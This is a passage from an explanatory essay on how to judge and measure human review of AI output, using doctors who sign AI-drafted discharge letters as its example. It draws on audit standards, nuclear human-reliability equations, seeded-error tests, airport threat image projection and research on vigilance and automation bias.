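None of this gives companies an exact standard. In MACPA's report on a panel discussion, *How much Is ‘enough’?*, Kevin McBride, a controller at Intel, complained of "a lack of clarity" about how precise management reviews must be. Auditors can at least compare the threshold with a materiality figure. A hospital that relies on a doctor's check would have to decide for itself which errors are too serious to miss.

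### Design and operation

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because it is badly performed, and auditors test for these separately. They test design effectiveness by asking whether the control would prevent or detect material errors if people with the necessary authority and competence performed it as prescribed. They test operating effectiveness by checking whether the control works as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

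In the branch example, a $1.2 million threshold is a design failure that a more diligent manager would not fix. A $15,000 threshold might be an adequate design if the forecasts were good, but the control would still fail in operation if the manager skipped the busy months, didn't understand the accounts, or had no authority to make a branch explain a difference.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most:

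1. *Inquiry* means asking people what they do. The manager says that she investigates every difference above the threshold.
2. *Observation* means watching them do it. The auditor sits beside the manager during one month's review.
3. *Inspection* means examining the documents the control leaves behind, such as the manager's questions to a branch and the invoices it sent in reply.
4. *Re-performance* means carrying out the control again independently. The auditor repeats the comparison for a past month and sees whether the manager identified the same differences.

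Inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control is effective, because the manager may honestly remember her work as more thorough than it was. People tend to be more careful when someone is watching, so observation may not show how they work on an ordinary evening. Re-performance is the only one of the four methods that directly compares what the reviewer found with what a proper review would have found.

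Auditors are also not allowed to conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been none for it to catch that year. They have to test the control itself, although finding no errors can affect how much testing they do.

A control can have occasional lapses and still be effective under these requirements. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. Auditors should also gather more evidence when the risk is higher, and they generally consider a control that depends on a person riskier than an automated one, provided that the company manages its software well.

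Evidence about a control becomes less reliable as people and systems change. PCAOB inspectors found audit teams that had tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and then only asked in general terms whether anything had changed. A hospital would make the same mistake if it relied all year on a pilot from the spring.

### Why a signature doesn't prove a review

The monthly comparison in the branch example is a *management review control*, in which a manager examines figures and follows up on anything unexpected. The PCAOB staff warn auditors that checking for a sign-off on such a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. The signature is the same whether the manager spent three hours comparing the figures or only opened and closed the file.

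The staff give a similar example in which the controllers of four branches compare expenses with forecasts and with the previous year, then discuss significant differences with the chief financial officer. An auditor who wants to rely on this review might first consider whether the forecasts are a sensible basis for comparison and whether the investigation threshold is low enough. For selected months, the auditor then obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. The auditor also attends some of the meetings, or reads summaries of them, to learn what the participants concluded and whether anyone corrected the errors.

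Reviewers often work from reports that software produces. If a branch's expense report leaves out some payments, even a careful controller will compare the wrong total with the forecast. Auditors must therefore test whether the report is complete and accurate, and inspectors found that some auditors had not done so. The same problem would arise if a hospital asked doctors to check AI drafts against a medication summary produced by the same model. If the model left the same medicine out of both, a doctor who compared every line would find no discrepancy.

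### The stricter rule for payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card data. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, allows an organisation to use a compensating control when a legitimate technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. It must also address any risk added by not meeting the original requirement, and go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires.

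Suppose a system sends administrators' passwords across a network without encryption. Complex passwords and a lockout after repeated wrong guesses would not compensate, because neither stops an eavesdropper from reading a password in transit, and both were already compulsory.

AS 2201 does not require a compensating control to go beyond existing duties, so an old monthly review can count if it is precise enough. For a hospital, the stricter rule is useful mainly because it prevents counting one safeguard twice. Suppose doctors already signed every letter before the AI tool arrived, and the hospital's earlier safety assessment assumed they would catch mistakes when they signed. Under the stricter rule, the hospital cannot count the same signatures as extra protection against the model's defect. It would need to add something, such as a comparison with the drug chart.

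An organisation that uses a compensating control for card data must record the constraint, the risk, and how it tested and will maintain the control. An assessor reviews the control every year. A compensating control cannot make up for missing a task that was due two quarters ago.

### How often the judgement is too lenient

These strict rules matter little if auditors apply them loosely. In their 2010 inspections, PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits by eight large firms. In 46 (15%), the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal control. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. In another 16% of the audits, the inspectors found less serious faults in the firm's work on internal control.

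These figures do not show how often auditors graded a deficiency too leniently, because an auditor can reach the right grade on poor evidence and inspectors do not choose audits at random. But some of the cases did concern this judgement. One audit team classified a set of problems as a significant deficiency rather than a material weakness because it believed compensating controls partly made up for them. The team concluded that one of those controls worked even though the control had missed an error larger than the team's own materiality figure.

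In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had corrected their published accounts after errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and the proportion fell over time. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, and more likely to if their auditor put in more effort.

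These weaknesses are easier to see in hindsight than they were at the time. Some companies and auditors may have missed the problem, and others may have found it but underestimated its severity. Readers cannot tell which happened from the published reports. Companies that restate their accounts are also a selected group, so the result cannot be used to estimate an error rate for companies in general. Still, the association with outside capital suggests that incentives affect what companies report. An AI deployer that assesses its own overseers has similar incentives, and often has no outside auditor.

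### Guidance on reviewing generative AI

Accounting bodies have begun to apply these ideas to generative AI, which produces text and other content. The most detailed guidance comes from COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations whose internal control framework many US companies use. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's outputs as assertions that need evidence. It also recommends checking by humans in proportion to the risk, including how fast harm could spread and how hard an error would be to detect.

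When a company uses AI to help approve accounting entries, the evidence it needs about the AI depends on whether management relies on it. If the AI matches entries to their supporting documents and management approves the result using only the AI's output, management is relying on the AI. The company then needs evidence about the AI itself, including a record of the model version and its instructions. If the AI suggests matches but an employee repeats the matching on all or some of the items and documents the review, this doesn't count as reliance, so the company may need less evidence about the AI.

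When an AI has a known deficiency, a reviewer who sees only its output depends on the component whose failure they are supposed to make up for. Repeating the work from the original documents gives the reviewer a separate basis for noticing the error.

Human review in the guidance ranges from repeating all of the AI's work to checking a sample of exceptions chosen by risk. A sample can reveal a rising error rate, but it cannot stop mistakes in unchecked items. Emett and colleagues also suggest letting software post entries automatically when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and sending the rest to a person. This saves time, but they warn that generative AI can be confidently wrong. If the known defect produces confident mistakes, the person may never see the cases that most need attention.

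One of their case examples resembles the monthly review of branch expenses. An AI process estimated and recorded expected costs from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the process failed to record the monthly cost. Staff found the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, but the late discovery delayed the accounts and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changed billing patterns, a monthly controller review of the process, and thresholds for investigation.

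The guidance also lists the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off as a possible measure of control over AI-generated judgements and forecasts. That percentage can show that a step was skipped, but it is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the output properly, for the reason the PCAOB staff gave in 2013. Another listed measure, the rate of invented content found by sampling, is more informative about the model. For AI-written summaries, the guidance suggests measuring how many need correction during review. A low figure could mean either that the summaries are good or that reviewers are missing errors.

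The PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to Fieldguide, a company that sells audit software. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that auditors who use AI remain responsible for supervision, review and their conclusions. The institute plans to add detail on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. For now, auditors have to test a person's review of AI output mostly under the general rules.

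### The doctor's signature under these tests

Materiality has to be judged differently when the precision test is applied to discharge letters. In accounts, materiality depends on an error's size relative to the whole, so a small error may be tolerable. But a letter that fails to tell a patient to stop taking atenolol can injure that patient however many other letters are correct. The hospital should therefore apply its limit to each letter and define it as the least serious error the doctor needs to catch. Monitoring only the overall rate of missing medicines, like comparing monthly totals, is not precise enough to catch a single dangerous letter.

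The instruction "read the draft and sign it" fails on design because a doctor could follow it perfectly and still miss the atenolol omission. Comparing the draft line by line with the drug chart is a better design, provided the chart records the medicines the patient took before admission and which of them a doctor stopped. If only an admission note records this, the doctor has to consult the note too.

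A compensating control also has to be precise enough for the type of error it is meant to catch. The doctors in Yesil's paediatric trial were much better at removing unsupported additions than at catching wrongly expanded abbreviations. If a wrong expansion could change a patient's treatment, a hospital with similar results would need another safeguard for abbreviations.

The hospital could ask the doctors whether the better design works in practice, but it would need other evidence too. Someone could watch a few of them work, preferably including a night shift. Software logs could show whether a doctor opened the drug chart before signing, though not whether the doctor read it. The strongest evidence would come from a pharmacist who independently checks a selection of the original drafts against the patients' records, then uses the signed letters to count the errors the doctors corrected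 and those they missed.

The pharmacist should include letters signed by locums and by doctors new to the ward, because the control has to work no matter who performs it. If any of these doctors lacks the authority to hold a letter back, the control is deficient in operation, even if they read the letters well.

Even this comparison shows little if the selected drafts were already correct. A hundred signed letters without a mistake could mean that the doctors caught every error or that the model made none that month. To tell which, the hospital has to know how many errors the drafts contained before the doctors saw them, or insert some errors deliberately.

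## Calculating and measuring how much risk a human check removes

A hospital that knows how many errors its AI drafts contain, and what share of them the doctors stop, can estimate how much harm still gets through. The estimate multiplies four numbers:

expected harm = cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × harm per missed error

The *detection rate* is the share of the model's errors that the doctor notices and stops. Suppose the hospital produces 10,000 discharge letters a month, and 2% of the drafts contain one serious error, such as a missing instruction to stop a medicine. If the doctors detect 90% of these 200 errors, 20 reach patients. If one missed error in twenty injures someone, the hospital should expect one injured patient a month, compared with ten if nobody checked the letters.

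A hospital can use this formula to compare fixing the model with improving the human check. Either halving the model's error rate or raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% would leave 10 missed errors a month. But the comparison assumes that each number can change without affecting the others, which is often false.

The formula also leaves out errors that the check introduces. If doctors wrongly alter one correct letter in a thousand, they add about ten errors a month, half as many as they miss.

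### Why an average detection rate misleads

Suppose 160 of the 200 errors are obvious, such as a dose a hundred times too large, and the doctors catch 98% of them. The other 40 are plausible, such as a tidy medication list that doesn't tell the patient to stop taking atenolol, and the doctors catch only 10% of them.

| Type of error | Errors a month | Detection rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 160 | 98% | 3.2 |
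| Plausible | 40 | 10% | 36 |
| All | 200 | 80.4% | 39.2 |

About 39 errors now reach patients each month, 36 of them plausible. The hospital could still have measured a 90% detection rate with the same doctors if its test had contained ten obvious errors for every plausible one.

If the developer repairs all the obvious errors, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the doctors' detection rate falls from about 80% to 10%, although they work as before. Each month 36 errors still reach patients. The repair has removed four-fifths of the model's errors but only about 8% of those that got past the doctors. A hospital that still used its old detection rate of 90% would expect only 4 missed errors a month.

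The solution is to apply the formula to each type of error separately and add the results. This also lets the hospital give each type its own figure for harm. Rates differed widely between types in the paediatric trial described earlier, where the doctors' combined rate for unsupported additions and wrongly expanded abbreviations was 55%, far below their rate for the additions and far above their rate for the abbreviations.

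### When the model and the doctor fail on the same cases

Hospitals that have not measured how often a competent checker misses an error may borrow a figure from the nuclear industry, which has published such figures for decades. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, issued Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's handbook on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. The draft estimates that a person who checks a colleague's routine work misses one error in ten with a checklist or written procedure, and one in five without written material. For a hands-on check that involves special measurements, the estimate is one in a hundred. The ranges around these figures are wide (from 5% to 50% for the checker with a checklist), and the estimates rest partly on expert judgement.

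A borrowed miss rate can be multiplied by the model's error rate only if the doctor is no more likely to miss the model's errors than the errors the borrowed rate was based on. In that case, if 2% of drafts are wrong and the borrowed miss rate is 10%, then 0.2% of letters, or 20 a month, go out wrong. THERP has equations for estimating how much difference dependence makes.

Swain and Guttmann wrote the equations in the table below for successive human tasks, including one person checking another. The equations give the probability that the second person fails when the first has failed, where *k* is the second person's probability of failure when there is no dependence. The last two columns apply the equations to the model and the doctor, with *k* at 10% and 200 errors a month.

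| Dependence | Equation | Errors the doctor misses | Missed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 29 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 46 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 110 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 |

For high dependence, the calculation is (1 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.55. Each equation raises the probability of failure from *k* towards 1, by a twentieth of the gap for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. When *k* is small, the level of dependence therefore affects the result far more than *k* does. A doctor who would miss 1% of errors when checking independently would miss 50.5% under high dependence.

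Analysts use judgement to choose the level of dependence. According to the handbook, dependence rises when two tasks are close in time and place, when they are functionally related, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. The handbook describes zero dependence between people as unusual and advises analysts who are unsure between two levels to choose the higher.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), a British report by the Process Safety Leadership Group, gives a more practical test. An analyst should ask why the checker would spot an error that the person doing the work missed. If there is no good answer, dependence is complete and the analyst should give the check no credit. The group warns that checking often reduces risk less than people expect, partly because a checker may assume that an experienced colleague got it right.

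How much risk a check removes can depend on the error, and against some errors it may remove none. The group's example is a worker who has to open a valve. If the worker forgets, the check may never happen, because the worker's report that the job is done prompts it. If the worker opens the wrong valve and then shows the checker which one to look at, the checker will confirm that it is open. If the worker opens the right valve only partway, the checker needs to see something the worker could not in order to catch the error.

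For a missing stop instruction, dependence is almost complete if the doctor reads only the draft. It might be low if the doctor also uses the drug chart and the chart is correct.

### How far to trust the dependence figures

The equations look more exact than the evidence behind them justifies. Swain and Guttmann rejected other ways of dividing the range between zero and complete dependence because the resulting joint failure probabilities seemed unrealistically low or too far from those for independent tasks. They called their own values interim, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years, as Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

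Yang and Park replace the five levels with a single percentage, the degree of dependence, which can take any value from 0 to 100. They estimated it from the errors of student operators who started up a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for the eight pairs of actions they list range from about 20% to 100%. Both actions failed in only one or two of the 12 to 16 trials behind each estimate, so the estimates are weak evidence about any particular pair. Yang and Park conclude from the wide range that no single level can describe the dependence between human actions. They have not yet examined whether analysts could use fewer than five levels.

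Analysts also disagree about how often to apply such corrections. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, which covers another method of human reliability analysis, argues that analysts should not expect to need them often and warns against overusing them. In 2021 the NRC presented a newer model in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

A hospital can avoid much of this dispute by measuring how often its doctors catch the model's own errors. That rate already includes the effect of dependence, so correcting the rate for dependence would count it twice.

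The equations are still useful when a hospital considers adding a second checker. Suppose the doctors miss 20 errors a month, and a pharmacist with a 10% miss rate then rereads every letter. If the pharmacist's misses were independent of the doctors', 2 errors would remain. For repeated checks of one person's work, the THERP handbook's rule is to assume high dependence between the checkers, which leaves 11 errors, and to give no credit for a third checker.

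Dependence can arise even if the two checkers never meet. Suppose the pharmacist, like the doctors, catches 98% of obvious errors and 10% of plausible ones. Each misses 19.6% of errors on average, so multiplying the averages predicts that about 8 of the original 200 get past both. Calculating separately for obvious and plausible errors gives about 32, nearly all of them plausible. The pharmacist misses 83% of the errors that the doctors missed, because plausible errors are hard for both to catch.

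### How much credit an operator gets in process safety

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots routinely have to quantify how reliable human checks are. In *layers of protection analysis*, they estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. One of these safeguards may be an operator who responds to an alarm.

The fuel-storage report gives the example of a weekly task with a 1% chance of a particular error each time, so the error will happen about 0.52 times a year. If that error starts to overfill a tank, and an operator fails to respond correctly to the high-level alarm one time in ten, the tank will overflow about 0.052 times a year, or about once every 19 years.

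Under the British edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, a company can claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1, or one in ten, for an ordinary alarm. This figure covers the sensor, the alarm signal, the operator and the valve together. To claim a lower one, the company must treat the whole arrangement as a formal safety system and have a specialist assess how reliably the operator observes, diagnoses, plans and acts. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also gives 0.1 as the typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system. It says 0.01 may be achievable at best, where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them.

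Even the ordinary credit has conditions. The operating instructions must include the correct response, and operators must have practised it. Someone must always be present to respond, and the alarm must have high priority and clearly indicate the hazard. The operator also needs enough time to finish the response before the process passes the point of no return. The report advises analysts to base that time on inexperienced staff and on experienced staff who have never seen this alarm. If the operator would have to ask a supervisor what to do, analysts should be cautious about giving any credit.

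The alarm must also be independent of whatever went wrong. In a worked example for a pressure vessel, Beedle (2020) assigns the operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1 when overpressure has one cause, but marks the same alarm as non-independent when it has another. The fuel-storage report applies the same reasoning to people, so in the simplest analysis an operator whose own mistake started the problem gets no credit for responding to the alarm. In the weekly example, the figure of once in 19 years therefore holds only if a different person responds.

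Analysts use these figures by convention when they lack better evidence, and the figures can be too generous for a particular site. Chambers (2016), of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, warns of optimistic claims about human reliability and notes that even a site's historical performance data may not be enough.

A hospital should not assume, without testing, that its doctors will detect 90% of the model's errors. That is the credit given to a trained operator with a clear alarm. Doctors get no alarm when the model leaves out a line about atenolol, and most of the letters they open are correct, so the conditions for that credit are not met.

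### Measuring the detection rate with seeded errors

In a *seeded test*, someone secretly places known errors among real cases and records how many the overseer catches. For the discharge letters, a pharmacist could take a draft that matches the patient's record, remove the instruction to stop atenolol, and put the draft in the doctor's normal queue. After the doctor signs, the software holds the letter until the pharmacist has recorded the result and restored the instruction if it is still missing. The doctors should know that these tests take place but not which letters are tests.

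The pharmacist should copy the seeded errors from earlier drafts where possible, so that they resemble the model's own. The hospital also needs a separate result for each type of error. Otherwise, it could get a good average from errors that anyone would notice.

The number of seeded errors needed depends on the claim. If the true detection rate were 95%, the probability of catching all *n* seeded errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. If the doctors catch 59 out of 59, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that they detect at least 95% of errors of that type. If they miss one, the test needs 93 errors to support the same claim.

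| Detection rate to support, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors if none missed | Seeded errors if one missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The hospital has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans 59 cases but, if the doctors miss one, adds 34 more for a total of 93 and passes them if they miss no others. Doctors with a true rate of exactly 95% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

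Showing that a check is poor takes much less evidence than showing that it is good. If doctors miss three of the first ten seeded errors, the hospital can already reject a 95% catch rate, because doctors who caught 95% of errors would miss three or more out of ten only about 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that each seeded error is a separate trial with the same chance of detection. If a hospital gives all 59 errors to one careful consultant, it learns little about the locum on the night shift. If it spreads them over thirty doctors, it learns about the group but almost nothing about any one of them. Pooling different types of error causes the same problem. A pooled test in the proportions of the earlier example would contain about 47 obvious errors and only 12 plausible ones, too few to support even a claim of 90% detection for the plausible errors, which matter most.

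Testing three types of error at this level takes at least 177 seeded letters. If the hospital ran them all in one month, the doctors would see nearly twice as many errors as usual. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, so the test could overstate the share of errors the doctors normally catch. Spreading the test over six months would add about 30 errors a month to the usual 200, but the hospital would wait longer for the result.

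### What airports learned from false threats

Airport security has used seeded tests on a large scale. Baggage screeners look at each X-ray image for a few seconds and almost never see a bomb, so their ordinary work provides little evidence of whether they would recognise one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records where it inserted each false threat, so it can calculate each screener's detection rate.

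The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 as a common suggestion for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The FAA later considered it for checked baggage. Maguire and Dunn wrote a test plan to find out whether false threats would measure, improve and maintain screeners' ability to detect improvised bombs.

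*Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback messages the software shows officers after they find a fake threat, miss one, or raise an alarm when the software has inserted nothing. The third message matters because the alarm may be real and somebody has to search the bag. The feedback turns each test into practice, which a hospital could copy by showing doctors the errors they missed.

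*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which also serves to identify officers whose detection is too weak. But the false threats do not always look real. Screeners who rated a representative sample of the images found visual artefacts in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. In later work, Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. An officer may learn to recognise an inserted image without recognising the bomb in it, and the measured detection rate will then be too high.

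Seeded discharge letters could have the same fault. If the pharmacist types a wrong dose in a different format from the model's, or always removes the last line of the medication list, doctors may learn to recognise the seeded errors. One way to check is to mix seeded letters with letters that contain the model's own errors and ask some doctors which are which. If they can tell, the pharmacist needs to make the seeded errors more like the model's.

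Researchers who study screening also count false alarms. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four possible outcomes, since a bag may or may not contain a threat and the officer may or may not send it for a second search. An officer who sent every bag for a second search would have a perfect detection rate but delay every passenger. Similarly, a doctor who rewrote every letter might catch most of the model's errors, but the hospital would lose the time the tool was meant to save. A seeded test should therefore include correct drafts and record how often doctors make them worse.

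An airport that measures performance continuously can use the results to test its working rules. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union limits officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image inspection, although little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of projection data that found detection declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. A hospital with enough seeded letters could look for a similar decline over a shift before deciding how many letters one doctor may sign.

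### What approval rates and review times can show

Seeded tests take work, so organisations often use numbers their software already collects, such as the approval rate (the share of outputs overseers accept) and the override rate (the share they change or reject). Neither is enough to calculate a detection rate, because neither includes the number of errors.

Suppose two wards each receive 10,000 draft letters, 200 of which contain a serious error, and the doctors on each ward change 200 letters. On the first ward, they change all 200 letters with errors. On the second, they change 40 letters with errors and 160 correct ones. Both wards have an override rate of 2% and an approval rate of 98%, but the second ward sends out 160 letters with serious errors and the first sends out none.

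A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example, the doctors correct about 161 letters a month before the developer repairs the obvious errors and about 4 afterwards. The number would also drop to 4 if the model stayed the same and nearly all the doctors stopped reading the letters. A hospital that sees such a drop has a reason to run a seeded test immediately, because it cannot tell from the log alone which of the two happened.

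Review times can disprove a claim that a letter was checked, but they cannot prove it. A doctor who signs a three-page letter four seconds after opening it has not compared its medication list with the drug chart. If the letter stays open for ten minutes, the doctor may have read it carefully or gone to answer the telephone. Signing quickly can also be reasonable if the doctor knows the patient well and checked the chart just before opening the draft. The most useful figure is probably the share of letters signed faster than anyone could carry out the prescribed comparison, since it puts an upper limit on how often the comparison took place.

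These numbers are still worth collecting because they cover every letter, while seeded tests cover only a small sample. They can also help the hospital decide where to test next. If one doctor changes 3% of drafts and a colleague with similar patients changes none, the hospital should find out why.

### Checklists, and when to repeat a test

Regulators and auditors face the same choice between evidence that is easy to collect and direct measurement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. A checklist item might be that the overseer has had adequate training, or that there is a stop button. An auditor can tick such items quickly, but an organisation could satisfy all of them while its overseers miss most errors. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time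 while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs and intervene correctly. This measures the overseers' performance directly, but it requires people trained to run such studies, and the result may not apply to another workplace.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by requiring a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper contains no trial of either method. It would make more sense to decide whether a test is needed based on the possible harm, because a checklist can give a clear answer even when the human check is poor. A hospital that relies on doctors to stop dangerous medication errors should test whether they do, even if the checklist shows no problems.

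Langer and colleagues also leave open how often to repeat the tests, including whether an update to the system or a change of staff should trigger one. The earlier example is a reason to retest after updates. The doctors' detection rate fell from 80% to 10% because the developer changed the model, while the doctors did nothing differently. A detection rate describes a particular group of people working with a particular version of the model, so an update can immediately make it obsolete.

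After an update, the hospital need not repeat everything at once. A pharmacist can first compare a sample of unreviewed drafts with the patients' records and count the errors by type. If only the proportions of error types have changed, the hospital can put the new counts into the formula with the old detection rate for each type. If the new model makes new kinds of errors, or makes old kinds more convincingly, the hospital needs new seeded errors. If the vendor updates the model without notice, the hospital has to keep sampling drafts to notice changes.

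### Errors that nobody can seed

A seeded test can only include errors that the person who designs it can recognise. A pharmacist who does not know that two drugs interact will not think to write a test letter that omits the warning. Even if doctors catch every seeded error, the test does not measure how often they catch errors the pharmacist does not know about. That rate is probably low, because the doctors have had similar training.

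Sometimes there is no agreed answer to test an overseer against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. An overseer who has to stop unfair decisions may catch those that violate one definition and let through those that violate another, so two competent examiners could score the same test differently.

Comparing two reviewers does not solve the problem either. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. A hospital could estimate its total errors the same way, by comparing the errors the doctor finds with those the pharmacist finds. In the earlier example, each finds about 161 errors and they have about 154 in common, so the method estimates a total of 168, but the true number is 200. It misses 32 because it assumes that the two reviewers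 find errors independently. Errors that no reviewer could find would not affect the estimate.

The hospital has to rely on later events to find such errors. A GP may see a patient with a dangerously slow pulse, discover that they are taking both atenolol and metoprolol, and report it. If the hospital traces the cause to the letter, it can add that type of error to its next test. Until then, its estimate of residual risk leaves those errors out, and any margin it adds for them is a guess.

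## When the overseer stops paying attention

A hospital's measured detection rate can fall even if the model, the doctors and the letters stay the same, because people may become less attentive than they were during the test. Psychologists have identified three separate reasons. Attention fades during a long watch, people overlook things that rarely appear, and people who already have a machine's answer check less for themselves. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

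### Attention fades during a watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals they were able to see. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948 in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*. Servicemen sat alone for two hours, watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer took a double step and the man had to press a key. The men missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

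Because most of the decline came early, short turns helped. When Mackworth had men alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they largely maintained their initial performance. This requires a second person for every post. Telling the men immediately whether they had caught or missed each signal also worked well, but an organisation can do this only if it already knows which signals are real.

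Mackworth's result applies most directly to someone who watches a process continuously, such as the pharmacist with a screen of ward statistics or the remote supervisor of a fleet of driverless cars. A doctor who opens letters one at a time works at their own pace and has a task to do for each one, so there is less reason to expect the same decline within half an hour.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

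The doctor has a different problem, which does not depend on how long the work has lasted. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). They asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, similar to luggage X-rays, and varied only how many of the images contained a tool.

| Images with a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
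|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People who seldom found anything gave up sooner on each image. This is a sensible way to save time when nearly every image is empty, but they sometimes stopped before looking in the right place. Some of the misses may also have happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and pressed it by mistake. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect almost disappeared if people could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections did not restore performance in more complicated, luggage-like images.

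The effect also occurs among experts at their normal work. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancers are rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

Rotation would not help here, since a fresh reader also expects to find nothing. Wolfe and colleagues had some success in 2007 with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people received feedback on every answer. A hospital could begin a shift with a few letters that contain known errors, as practice rather than as a seeded test. It would have to repeat this regularly, and nobody has shown how long the benefit would last for someone reading letters.

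### People accept the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), with 80 students performing a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Everyone had gauges, and the researchers told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

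Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events that the gauges showed but the aid failed to announce. Students who had only the gauges responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Skitka and colleagues called these *omission errors*, in which people fail to act because the machine did not prompt them, and *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong prompt. A doctor makes an omission error by signing a letter that lacks the instruction to stop atenolol, and a commission error by signing one with a wrong dose.

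Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots also missed about half of the events that their automation failed to announce. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that this bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it. They attribute it to people moving their limited attention to other tasks when a machine seems to be working well. The effect is therefore strongest when people have several things to do at once. It can also occur when a person looks straight at a gauge that contradicts the automation but doesn't take in the reading.

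Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested in 2000 whether adding a second person or training people about automation bias would reduce errors. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid did not announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A hospital that warns its doctors about AI mistakes can therefore expect the warning to help more when the AI gives a wrong dose than when it leaves out an instruction.

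### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms. She observed that a designer automates a process because people are unreliable, then leaves a person to monitor the automation and handle whatever it cannot. Citing Mackworth's work, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators who seldom step in also lose the skills they would need to take over.

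As a machine becomes more reliable, the person monitoring it becomes less able to catch and handle its failures. With fewer failures to respond to, the person is less alert, gets less practice, and has more reason each day to think that checking is a waste of time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

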